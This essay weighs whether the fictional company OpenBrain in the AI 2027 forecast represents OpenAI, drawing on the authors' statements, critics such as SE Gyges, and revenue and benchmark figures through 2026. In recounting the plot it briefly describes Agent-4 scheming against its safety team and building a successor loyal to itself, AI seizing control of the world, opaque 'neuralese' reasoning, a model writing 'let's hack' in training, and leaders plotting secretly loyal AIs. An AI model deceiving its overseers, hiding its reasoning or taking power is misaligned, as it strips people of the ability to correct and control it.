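# Is OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, meant to be OpenAI?

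## The scenario, its two invented companies and what the authors said about them

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs to about fifty pages and follows the development of AI from mid-2025, covering 2027 month by month. In the story, that is the year machines overtake people at every kind of mental work. The plot centers on two invented companies, OpenBrain, which leads the field in the United States, and DeepCent, which leads it in China.

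Many readers have taken OpenBrain for a thinly disguised OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and DeepCent for a thinly disguised DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. The authors say OpenBrain is a placeholder for whichever American lab is ahead at the time. By their account, it corresponds to OpenAI only while OpenAI is in the lead.

### The authors and their link to OpenAI

The scenario's link to OpenAI is Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI. Of the five short biographies on the scenario's web page, only his mentions the company. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had worked on the policy research team, thinking about what OpenAI should do to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks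 as a person. He said he left in April 2024 because he had "gradually lost hope" that OpenAI would become the kind of company that could handle AGI responsibly. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, later told listeners that he had put millions of dollars in equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left.

Kevin Roose reported in an April 2025 New York Times column that Kokotajlo, while at OpenAI, wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The subject of *AI 2027* was therefore part of his work at OpenAI. He had also written a scenario like this before, in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like".

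The other four came from elsewhere. Lifland is a competitive forecaster who had researched the robustness of AI systems. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and had worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dean was finishing computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined to turn the group's material into a readable narrative.

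Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and took comments from more than a hundred people. On the web page, they say they drew on extrapolated trends, the war games, expert feedback, earlier forecasting successes and "experience at OpenAI", the only company on the list.

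Those three words are good evidence that the text draws on inside knowledge of OpenAI, but weaker evidence that OpenBrain is meant to be OpenAI. The authors do not say which details came from that experience, and Kokotajlo's work there was largely about the race as a whole. Still, someone who knows one leading lab from the inside will probably draw on it when describing any leading lab, even without meaning to portray that one.

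### The plot, as far as the companies matter

By late 2025 in the story, OpenBrain is building the largest datacentres in the world and has a public model called Agent-0. Its strategy is to make AI that is good at AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. The authors track this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster the company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research with it achieves what would take a week and a half without it. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. Meanwhile, China is short of advanced chips and has begun to gather its best researchers around DeepCent, which was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and DeepCent starts working to run it efficiently.

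OpenBrain then builds Agent-3, which codes better than any person, and by September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research. The multiplier is now about 50, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to The New York Times. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and AI ends up in control of the world. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in charge.

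OpenBrain's American rivals play a small part in the scenario. In July 2027 they push for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, and fail. The following month the White House draws up a contingency plan to take over their datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The plot depends on a single front-runner, with the model most worth stealing and one boardroom in which to decide whether to stop. Four evenly matched labs would have made a much messier story. Some of OpenBrain's resemblance to a particular company may come from its central role, since a company at the centre of a story needs an office, a staff and a chief executive.

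### What the authors wrote about OpenBrain

AI 2027 introduces OpenBrain in its chapter on late 2025. The authors write in parentheses that, to avoid "singling out any one existing company", they will describe "a fictional artificial general intelligence company, which we'll call OpenBrain". They imagine its competitors to be "3–9 months behind". In a footnote, they say DeepCent is also an invented name, used to avoid picking one of several strong Chinese developers.

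The first half of that explanation, the reason for inventing a name, does not settle much, since a writer might invent one precisely because the real company behind it is easy to recognise. The remark about the others is more informative. Its only detail about OpenBrain is that the company is a few months ahead of everybody else. If that lead is what defines the company, then OpenBrain stands for whichever real lab is in front, and the rest, possibly including OpenAI, are "the others".

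AI 2027 does use the name in this way in a footnote about whether anyone would catch Agent-4 scheming. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are unsure how much effort "the leading AI company" will put into such work, or how much expertise its staff will have. "Our fictional OpenBrain represents our best guess", they add, and the true level could easily be much higher or much lower. If they had meant OpenAI, they would more naturally have written that they were unsure about OpenAI's plans and staff, which Kokotajlo was in a position to discuss.

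The authors say they made concrete predictions so that people could judge years later who was right. One of these is the date on which OpenBrain will have a superhuman coder. Because OpenBrain does not exist, that prediction can be checked only if the company stands for something real, which could be OpenAI or whichever company is in the lead. Dean chose the second reading in the Compute Forecast, a supplement on chips and money, where he treats OpenBrain as a maximum over the leading labs.

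The disclaimer has the same wording in the PDF, on the web page and in the copy of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The authors have since added notes to the web page, dated July, November and December 2025, to correct or update what they had said about timing. In the November note, added "to prevent misunderstandings", they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They have not changed the sentences about OpenBrain, although many readers had misunderstood those too, if their account is right.

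### Roose's "composite"

Roose visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their office the week before the scenario came out. He wrote in his column that the group had decided against singling out a particular company, "instead creating a composite out of the leading American AI labs". People who reject the idea that OpenBrain is a portrait of OpenAI tend to cite the word "composite", but it comes from Roose's paraphrase. He puts it in parentheses without quotation marks, though he quotes both men directly on other points. It may be something they told him or his own interpretation. In the scenario, the authors use the word "fictional".

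OpenBrain could be a composite, a stand-in or both. A composite takes something from each of several companies, so one would expect OpenBrain to combine pieces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A stand-in only has to be in first place and need not resemble any real company. OpenBrain would be both if the authors assembled it from what they knew about several labs and then put it in the lead. Roose's report shows only that he came away believing they had no single company in mind, having just spent time with two of them.

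### What Kokotajlo has said since

On 15 May 2025, six weeks after publication, The New York Times ran an interview with Kokotajlo by its columnist Ross Douthat, which also circulates as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Asked what happens when the AI systems turn out to have goals their makers didn't intend, Kokotajlo retold the scene in which the story splits and called the company in it "the leading A.I. company in the United States". This is the stand-in reading almost word for word. It is slightly better evidence than a prepared disclaimer because Douthat had asked about the plot, not which company Kokotajlo meant. A moment later, Kokotajlo named ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples of current models that lie to people.

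Kokotajlo spoke similarly on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode recorded with the host, Rodriguez, on 9 September 2025. He said the scenario might seem wild to outsiders, but less so to people at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, many of whom expected something like it. He cited Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as chief executives who talk openly about building such systems within a few years.

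When 80,000 Hours pressed him on whether the theft of a model was plausible, he cited conversations with security staff at "these companies", some of whom assumed that Chinese intelligence had already got in. If the spy plot came from those conversations, at least part of OpenBrain's story draws on more than one lab, which fits Roose's word rather well.

The latest of these statements is from 3 August 2026, when Kokotajlo recorded an episode with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, about his group's newer scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A". He summarized AI 2027 by saying that in it "the companies succeed at automating AI research in 2027", although the story has one company doing this. Later in the episode, he described automating AI research as handing over to machines everything that "Anthropic and OpenAI are currently doing".

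These statements all come from Kokotajlo, mostly in passing, and concern what he meant. He may still have drawn on OpenAI more heavily than he intended. But there is little reason to suspect that he had OpenAI in mind and was afraid to say so. He had risked a great deal of money to keep the right to criticise the company by name, and he had used that right in public before *AI 2027* came out.

The most revealing exchange took place in writing, under *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the discussion forum LessWrong. The critic objected to rolling all the American labs into one, and pointed out that OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner and no longer was. Somebody who wrote of "our wargames", and who was therefore probably on the scenario's team, replied that the labs stay separate in those exercises. This person had come to see the race as closer than the scenario made it, and counted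 that against the idea of a single clear leader, but still thought the idea a reasonable guess. Even if the labs were level for now "due to OpenAI faltering", regression to the mean would give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years. (Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusual state of affairs, here an unusually tight race, to drift back towards the ordinary one.)

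The writer of that reply describes OpenAI as the lab that used to be ahead, and says the race had tightened because OpenAI stumbled. The writer expected the lead to return, but wrote only that "one company" would hold it. If the writer was indeed one of the authors, then at least one of them had pictured OpenAI in first place when the scenario came out, and was ready to see another lab take that place without thinking that OpenBrain had become a different company.

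## Why readers took OpenBrain to be OpenAI

The fullest statement of the view that OpenBrain portrays OpenAI is "AGI: Probably Not 2027", an essay the blogger SE Gyges wrote in August 2025, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Gyges calls OpenBrain "a lightly fictionalized version of OpenAI" and dismisses AI 2027's disclaimer. Gyges mostly writes "OpenAI" in place of "OpenBrain", at one point pretending to apologize for the slip.

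Nobody seems to have polled readers, so it is hard to tell how many agree. The idea was familiar enough that S.K., a commenter who answered the essay almost line by line, had already written an alternative scenario partly to avoid it. In that scenario, the rival companies' AIs end up in one merged project. Not everyone who has written about the question thinks OpenBrain is OpenAI. Gyges mentions a few who thought of Google DeepMind, and Roose took OpenBrain to be a composite.

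Gyges also makes the weaker claim that a reader who does not follow the industry closely will probably think of OpenAI, whatever the authors intended. This is harder to dispute. In April 2025, OpenAI was the AI company that most people could name, so anyone asked to imagine an unnamed American front-runner was likely to picture it.

### The clues that fit OpenAI

The name is much of the reason readers took OpenBrain to be OpenAI. OpenAI was the only leading American lab with "Open" in its name, and "Brain" is a natural word for an AI company. "Brain" may also refer to Google Brain, an AI research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, which would make the name a combination of OpenAI and Google. This is a guess from the spelling that no author has confirmed. Even if it is right, a reader who has never heard of Google Brain would notice only the reference to OpenAI.

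The document that governs OpenBrain's models also has an OpenAI name. OpenAI calls its written account of how its AI should behave the Model Spec, and OpenBrain has a "Spec". The term recurs in the plot of *AI 2027*. Agent-4 is dangerous because it has not absorbed the Spec in the right way, and in the slowdown ending the Oversight Committee takes control of changes to the Spec. *AI 2027* says the Spec's language seems to imply a "chain of command" with company leadership at the top. "The chain of command" is also a section heading in the version of OpenAI's document that *AI 2027* links to.

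OpenBrain also has an alignment team, which tries to give its AI the goals the company intends. In a footnote, AI 2027 defines this team as whoever is working on the problems "the Superalignment team was trying to solve". It doesn't say whose team that was, presumably because the authors expected readers to know. The Superalignment team belonged to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it from July 2023 until May 2024, when both left and the company dissolved it.

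OpenBrain also follows what AI 2027 calls the "Leike & Sutskever (2023) playbook". The company first uses existing methods to train Agent-3, a model that can greatly speed up alignment research, to follow the Spec. It then tests and monitors Agent-3 to see whether the training worked. Once satisfied, the staff use Agent-3 to find better ways of aligning the next model. Two of the training methods, deliberative alignment and weak-to-strong generalization, come from OpenAI.

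The team and the playbook are weaker evidence than they seem. By April 2025, the two men behind the plan had both gone to competitors, Leike to Anthropic and Sutskever to a company he had founded. The footnote about the team also uses the word "whoever" and refers to a group that no longer existed. It seems to describe a job that any leading lab would have to give to somebody, with OpenAI's old team as the best-known example.

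"Feel the AGI" was a slogan of Sutskever's at OpenAI, and AI 2027 links the phrase to a news story about OpenAI's chief scientist. But the scenario first applies it to the Chinese Communist Party, which is "starting to feel the AGI" in mid-2026. It applies the phrase to OpenBrain's staff a year later, when "Feeling the AGI" gives way to "Feeling the Superintelligence". Because the scenario doesn't reserve the phrase for OpenBrain, it is weak evidence that the company is meant to be OpenAI.

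The best clues are two passages about who controls OpenBrain. By September 2027 in the story, the staff can barely follow what their AIs are doing, and AI 2027 compares their relationship with the AIs to the board of directors' relationship with the company. The joke depends on the board being formally in charge but unable to keep up with the company. A month later, the White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but "backs off after intense employee protests".

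Something very similar had happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. In the story, the White House rather than the board wants to replace the chief executive, and it gives up before doing so. Still, no other leading lab had been through anything like it, and the authors, one of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, very likely had it in mind.

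The resemblance to the Altman affair does not quite show that OpenBrain is meant to be OpenAI. The affair was the only public example of employees at a leading lab defeating an attempt to remove their chief executive, so anyone predicting how another lab's staff would react would have started from it. The passage is more likely if the authors were depicting OpenAI, but it is not surprising if they were depicting a generic leading lab.

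OpenBrain's employees work from a San Francisco office, the company has about 3,000 people in early 2026, and it gets its computing power in collaboration with a large cloud provider. None of these details suggests Google, but all except perhaps the headcount would fit Anthropic about as well as OpenAI.

### The clues that fit somebody else

One could collect phrases in the same way to make a respectable case that OpenBrain is Anthropic. OpenBrain trains its models to be helpful, harmless and honest, a formula that Anthropic's researchers made popular. In a box on how the models' goals develop, the web version of *AI 2027* describes a prompt for a helpful, harmless, honest chatbot "made by Anthropic". Shortly afterwards it gives the identity that Agent-3 acquires in training, which is the same formula with OpenBrain in Anthropic's place.

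By June 2027 OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and AI 2027 credits him.

In several places, AI 2027 names OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions of the same thing side by side. Its footnote on the Spec explains that OpenAI uses that word and Anthropic says "Constitution". It cites one method from each company for teaching a model its Spec. Its list of who has access to Agent-2 includes 15 people from "Preparedness- or RSP-type teams". OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities are its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's are its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. There would have been no need to mention RSP if OpenBrain were simply meant to be OpenAI.

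Gyges noticed that one of these borrowings, OpenBrain's training method, is a variation on Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Gyges took OpenBrain to be OpenAI and so called it bizarre to attribute the method to OpenAI. The borrowing makes sense if OpenBrain is a generic leader that uses the best methods its industry has come up with.

OpenAI also appears under its own name, mainly in the footnotes and explanatory boxes. The authors mention its $200-a-month subscription, compare its o1 model with DeepSeek's R1, and describe a training run in which its researchers caught a model writing "let's hack". One box explains "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. The authors write there that, as far as they knew, leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet adopted it in their best models. In the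 story, OpenBrain adopts it in 2027.

AI 2027 mentions both OpenAI and OpenBrain, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they are different companies. The passages about OpenAI describe the world up to early 2025, while those about OpenBrain are set in the future, and a writer could easily use both names for one company at different dates. A scene with OpenAI among the companies trailing OpenBrain would have settled the question, but AI 2027 never names the American labs that trail OpenBrain.

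The vocabulary in AI 2027 comes from across the industry, with a tilt towards OpenAI, and the boardroom history comes from OpenAI alone. That is roughly what one would expect from a group that wanted a generic leading company and whose lead author had worked at OpenAI.

### The scenario as an investor pitch

Gyges's main argument is about OpenAI's finances. The company took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion in 2025. It was trying to raise $40 billion, which would last five years at that rate. Competition prevented it from raising prices much or cutting research. Gyges concluded that OpenAI would be out of business by 2030 unless it found more money or its research produced something vastly more profitable than anything it sold.

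The scenario describes such a rescue. By October 2027, OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion and has annual revenue of $191 billion. Gyges writes that someone raising money for OpenAI from investors who would believe anything could simply read them the story aloud.

Gyges's essay suggests that working at OpenAI shaped how Kokotajlo sees the field. On this account, a company that depends on investors looks harder for reasons to believe in its technology than for reasons to doubt it, and its employees spend years surrounded by those reasons to believe. Kokotajlo spent thousands of hours thinking about how OpenAI could win a race, and still saw the field that way after he quit. Gyges compares him to someone who has left a religion but kept most of its doctrine. The essay does not accuse anyone of taking OpenAI's money to write AI 2027. Gyges thinks the authors mean well, and treats any OpenAI stock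 Kokotajlo may still hold as very weak evidence of bias.

Gyges gives the example of the method behind the forecast for a superhuman coder. It depends on whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, whether their trends will continue, and whether a model that gets top marks will speed up research very much. Gyges would answer "maybe" to each question. The forecast assumes something close to yes, which is also the answer that would benefit OpenAI most.

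One commenter, who had known Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI, found all this ridiculous, given the other authors' backgrounds and Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his equity. Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views for years before joining. The commenter also objected to how often disagreement is put down to bias, since people often disagree for actual reasons.

Gyges granted that Kokotajlo was sincere and had long been interested in self-improving AI. But Gyges thought it unlikely that Kokotajlo had held such specific views about the path, the business and the politics before starting at OpenAI in 2022.

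*AI 2027* lists what Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario got right: step-by-step reasoning by models, gains from letting them compute for longer, US controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. So he was already thinking about computing power and limits on access to it, an emphasis that Gyges describes as a blind spot OpenAI spreads everywhere. The list does not show that he had already imagined a single dominant company, the part that matters most for OpenBrain. His giving up equity is good evidence that he was not trying to please OpenAI, but little evidence of which company he pictured when he wrote.

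S.K. argued that the story would make sense as written if OpenBrain were another company. Gyges answered "Maybe," but said Google would have behaved differently. Because it has plenty of cash, it would be more likely to keep a greatly improved model for its own use instead of selling it to the public.

But OpenBrain does much the same. It keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house for months, and in July 2027 it releases only a smaller, cheaper version of Agent-3. When S.K. pointed to these smaller versions, Gyges admitted not having considered them, but replied that a small model can still leak the abilities of the large one that trained it. That may be a good objection to OpenBrain's safety policy, but it doesn't help identify the company. The argument from cash doesn't either, since Anthropic also sells its models and needs investors.

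### The charge of autocracy

Gyges's most serious point is about the slowdown ending. After the government merges the trailing labs into OpenBrain, a few of the people in charge fantasize about taking over the world. They could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, then let them spread through the government, the economy and the army. AI 2027 adds that people have discussed this danger in private for at least a decade, and gives the example of an old email from Sutskever to Elon Musk and Altman about how OpenAI could avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

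Gyges thought this looked like a hint that OpenAI in particular is trying to set up some kind of autocracy, and argued that if the authors believed that, they had a duty to say so plainly and focus on it. S.K. replied that they had devoted two whole boxes to power grabs and who would rule the future. This did not satisfy Gyges, who thought a named company's real plan for world domination would matter more than almost anything else in the document.

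The objection would be strong if OpenBrain were OpenAI, but the people tempted to seize control in *AI 2027* belong to a leadership that by then includes chief executives from several companies, senior officials and the President. *AI 2027* even spells out the excuse a President might make to himself for doing so. In the email, Sutskever was arguing against a structure that would let one person become a dictator, and he mentioned a fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might become one. The warning applies to anybody who controls such systems, and *AI 2027* states it openly and at length. One can still say that the warning should have been more prominent, but there is no hidden accusation against OpenAI.

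### What is left if OpenBrain is not OpenAI

If OpenBrain is not OpenAI, the story is no longer a pitch to investors about a miracle that arrives just before OpenAI runs out of money. It could still serve as a pitch for any lab that depends on outside capital, including Anthropic, because such labs benefit if investors believe that a small lead in automated research will grow into a huge one. But it would be a peculiar pitch for a company that lets Chinese spies operate inside it for years, has a net approval rating of minus 35% by July 2027, and in one of the two endings builds the AI that leads to almost everyone's death. Gyges answers that the authors are believers who added a dissenting warning to a creed they otherwise accept.

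Gyges's complaint that AI 2027 erases OpenAI's American competitors does not depend on which company OpenBrain represents. S.K. replied that the rivals are still there, only with weaker models and slower research. That is true, but the authors had to assume this gap to get the plot they wanted, and readers can dispute the assumption whichever lab is in the lead.

One objection is wrong whether or not OpenBrain is meant to be OpenAI. Gyges offered to bet any amount that OpenAI's coding assistants would not make its algorithms improve 50% faster than its competitors' in early 2026. S.K. pointed out that the 50% figure is the progress multiplier, which does not measure competitors, and Gyges conceded the mistake. Gyges still doubted that coding assistants would speed up research that much.

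The complaint about China mostly holds up. Gyges argues that the arms race with DeepCent takes up so much of the story that officials come away more afraid of losing than of building something dangerous, which suits any American lab that wants public money and light regulation. Gyges later pointed to Vice President JD Vance, who told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Another commenter thought it remarkable that a vice president had not dismissed the idea outright.

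## OpenBrain as whichever company leads: the numbers and the record since 2025

The clearest definition of OpenBrain is in a LessWrong comment thread. In April 2025 a reader there doubted that OpenBrain could earn as much as projected. Dean, who comments as romeo, replied that the forecast was for OpenBrain's revenue, not OpenAI's, and that OpenBrain's was roughly "MAX(OpenAI, Anthropic, GDM (AI-only), xAI, etc.)". This means the highest revenue at any of the leading labs, including Elon Musk's xAI and counting only the AI business of Google DeepMind (GDM).

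Dean added in a footnote that the match is not exact, because the company with the best AI may not earn the most. OpenBrain is the leader in capability, which he measures by the AI R&D progress multiplier, so its counterpart at a given date is the American lab whose research gains most from its own AI. That lab's revenue is the figure to compare with OpenBrain's, and the highest revenue in the industry is only an upper limit on it. Dean thought OpenBrain would probably come close to that limit, since a company so far ahead could win a large share of the market without a monopoly.

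The summary on the AI 2027 site also describes OpenBrain as "the leading U.S. AI project". So if Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in mid-2026, OpenBrain corresponds to OpenAI in the early chapters and to Anthropic in the later ones, and the forecast can still come true.

### OpenAI's numbers in OpenBrain's accounts

Even so, most of OpenBrain's numbers start from OpenAI's. In the section of the *Compute Forecast* (2025) that projects who will use the world's AI chips, Dean assumes that OpenAI will lead in 2027. He calls the result "just an illustration" of what would happen if OpenAI stayed ahead. In his projection, OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% in 2027, the share OpenBrain has in the story. Anthropic goes from 4% to 11%, xAI from 2% to 12%, and Google's work on AGI from 6% to 16%, which is four-fifths of OpenAI's share even though OpenAI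 is assumed to lead.

Dean also uses OpenAI to work out what a leading company does with its chips. He estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 40% of its computing power to train models, 30% to serve customers and 20% to generate artificial training data. He then uses these figures to project how the leading company will divide its computing power.

He projects revenue by extending the trend from OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 to roughly $4 billion in 2024, with growth slowing a little each year. This gives the leading company $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. The projection is based only on two years of one company's sales and a judgment about how well AI agents will sell.

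A panel in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, less than Dean's $45 billion, and $40 billion in computing costs, so the company loses money before paying any staff. With Dean's figure, it would have $5 billion left after paying for computing.

OpenBrain's accounts therefore look like OpenAI's, but OpenAI was the obvious place to start because it led on revenue and the press had reported its costs in some detail. Dean writes that if Google or Meta took the lead, the projections would cover only its AI business, as if that were a separate company like OpenAI or Anthropic. He also writes that his figures for the leader could describe the "top 1-3 AI companies", in which case OpenBrain need not be a single company. For one section he assumes that OpenAI leads, which he would not have had to do if OpenBrain were OpenAI.

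Dean also cites FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for the idea that OpenBrain could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027. FutureSearch looked at how long companies had taken to grow from $1 billion in annual revenue to $100 billion. Microsoft took 28 years, Google 14 and ByteDance six. Four years would be a record, but it fit the trend of shrinking times. Dean acknowledged on LessWrong that FutureSearch had assumed in places that OpenAI would be the leader, but he said this did not mean that OpenBrain and OpenAI were supposed to be equal.

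FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), a forecast from May 2025, gave a median of $39 billion a year for OpenAI's revenue in mid-2027, with an 80% chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenBrain's $100 billion is far above that range. Even $70 billion would have required AI agents that could replace people in customer service, software engineering and research.

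Most of this difference arises because Dean's revenue figures assume that AI becomes as capable as it does in the story. He agreed that $140 billion was not a good median forecast for 2027 without that assumption. The difference also weakens Gyges's charge that the scenario amounts to an investor pitch for OpenAI. A month after the scenario came out, the forecasters Dean had relied on for OpenBrain's revenue were telling readers that OpenAI was "no longer setting the pace".

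### Why the leader's forecast is not OpenAI's

Some of the difference would remain even without the plot, because the highest of several uncertain numbers is higher on average than any one of them. Suppose two labs will each earn either 30 or 60, independently and with equal chances. Each lab earns 45 on average, but the higher earner averages 52.5, because there is only a one-in-four chance that both earn 30. With four such labs, the top earner would average a little over 58, because there is only a one-in-16 chance that all four earn 30.

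A forecast of 52.5 for OpenBrain is therefore consistent with a forecast of 45 for OpenAI. Anyone who took 52.5 as a prediction about OpenAI would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was too optimistic.

The effect is smaller if the labs tend to do well or badly together, which they probably do to some extent because they all depend on how quickly the technology improves. It disappears if the lab with the best AI is no more likely than its rival to earn more.

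Dean extended OpenAI's trend and used the result for the leader, whoever that might be, instead of calculating a maximum like this. If OpenAI was only one of several labs with a good chance of leading, this method should have made OpenBrain's revenue too low, other things being equal.

### Whether one lab can pull away

Dean's definition doesn't specify how far the leader is ahead of the other companies. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects to treating the American labs as one, arguing that they were so close together that this left out much of the race. It also predicts that each lab's progress will keep helping the others advance. Researchers talk at parties, and when they change jobs they take what they know with them, whatever agreements they have signed. Labs publish some of their results, and spies get hold of others.

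The authors expected the gaps to widen. Dean explains in the *Compute Forecast* that he models a single leader because a lead should compound. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and does more of the company's research.

If a rival stays three months behind, that gap represents more research as the progress multiplier rises. At a multiplier of 1.5, the leader does four and a half months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research in three months. If the multiplier stayed at 50, roughly its level with Agent-4 in the story, the leader would do more than twelve years' worth. Diminishing returns would reduce this, as *AI 2027* points out, but the leader could still get much further ahead.

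A close race in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against one company pulling far ahead later, when AI might be doing most of the research. But the scenario already has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead in late 2025, before a lead would have had much time to compound, and that claim can be checked now.

### Which lab has led since 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in a July update. To check their predictions for OpenBrain's finances, they used figures for OpenAI, whose annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than in the scenario, where companies had reached that value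 by June.

This doesn't show that they thought of OpenBrain as OpenAI, because OpenAI also had the highest revenue of any lab at the time. For other predictions, they used whichever company had the relevant result. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.1, while the scenario had predicted 85%. They used Anthropic's Claude Code as their example of a coding agent catching on, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the largest training run. Choosing the best result for each prediction may make the forecast look slightly more accurate, since no single lab had to do well at everything.

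OpenAI also had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI chips, equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100s. Dean had forecast about 9% for the leading company at that point. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a little over 1 million H100s, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, but it is unclear how many DeepMind used.

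Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in 2026. Its annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, less than half of OpenAI's, but had risen to $30 billion by the end of March. Anthropic first took in more than OpenAI in the second quarter, $11.6 billion against about $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Tech Brew cited in August. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August, and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion at the end of July. A funding round in May also took Anthropic past OpenAI in valuation, as *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reported.

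Part of Anthropic's revenue lead comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue also included such sales in full, and that the figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. Raising OpenAI's second-quarter revenue by the same proportion gives about $9.4 billion, still less than Anthropic's. By September, though, the two companies' revenues may have been close.

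Either company can be made to match OpenBrain's revenue for 2026. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, and Fortune reported in December that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That puts OpenAI on course for about $35 billion in 2026, the same as OpenBrain in the scenario's panel. If Anthropic has merely kept up its July pace, it will earn more than the $45 billion in Dean's table. But the forecast was for the leading company, which on these figures will have earned a good deal more than $35 billion. Somebody from the grading side had already said this in a 2026 exchange on Second Thoughts, when revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been in February and valuation had roughly caught up.

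The lead in capability has changed hands more often. At the start of 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In April, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, which beat its rivals on almost every test Anthropic ran, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Mythos scored 64.7% with tools, and no other model in the comparison scored above 53.1%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, it led by only 94.5% to 94.3%.

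OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later held the record on Epoch's index, with 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it with 174 when it was released on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equalled about four months of progress, just inside the scenario's range of three to nine months. On 17 November, however, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's lead had disappeared within eight days and was not much like OpenBrain's.

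These comparisons cover only models that companies have announced, but OpenBrain's main advantage is in what it keeps secret. In the story, several rivals match its public model in early 2026, and it responds by releasing a better one it has been using internally. A tie between public models could hide a similar gap. But a lab with a large secret lead would probably not let a competitor hold the public record for long, unless it had safety or security reasons not to release its best model.

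Each lab's progress multiplier would show which one is OpenBrain, if anybody could measure it. The AI Futures Project said in a reply on its blog that it was very uncertain how much AI was speeding up research. After *AI 2027* came out, the evaluator METR published a study in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and it now thinks the speed-up at the end of that year was about what it had originally estimated for the start. Ranking labs by such an uncertain effect would be guesswork, so for now no American lab is clearly OpenBrain.

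### How the authors describe the race now

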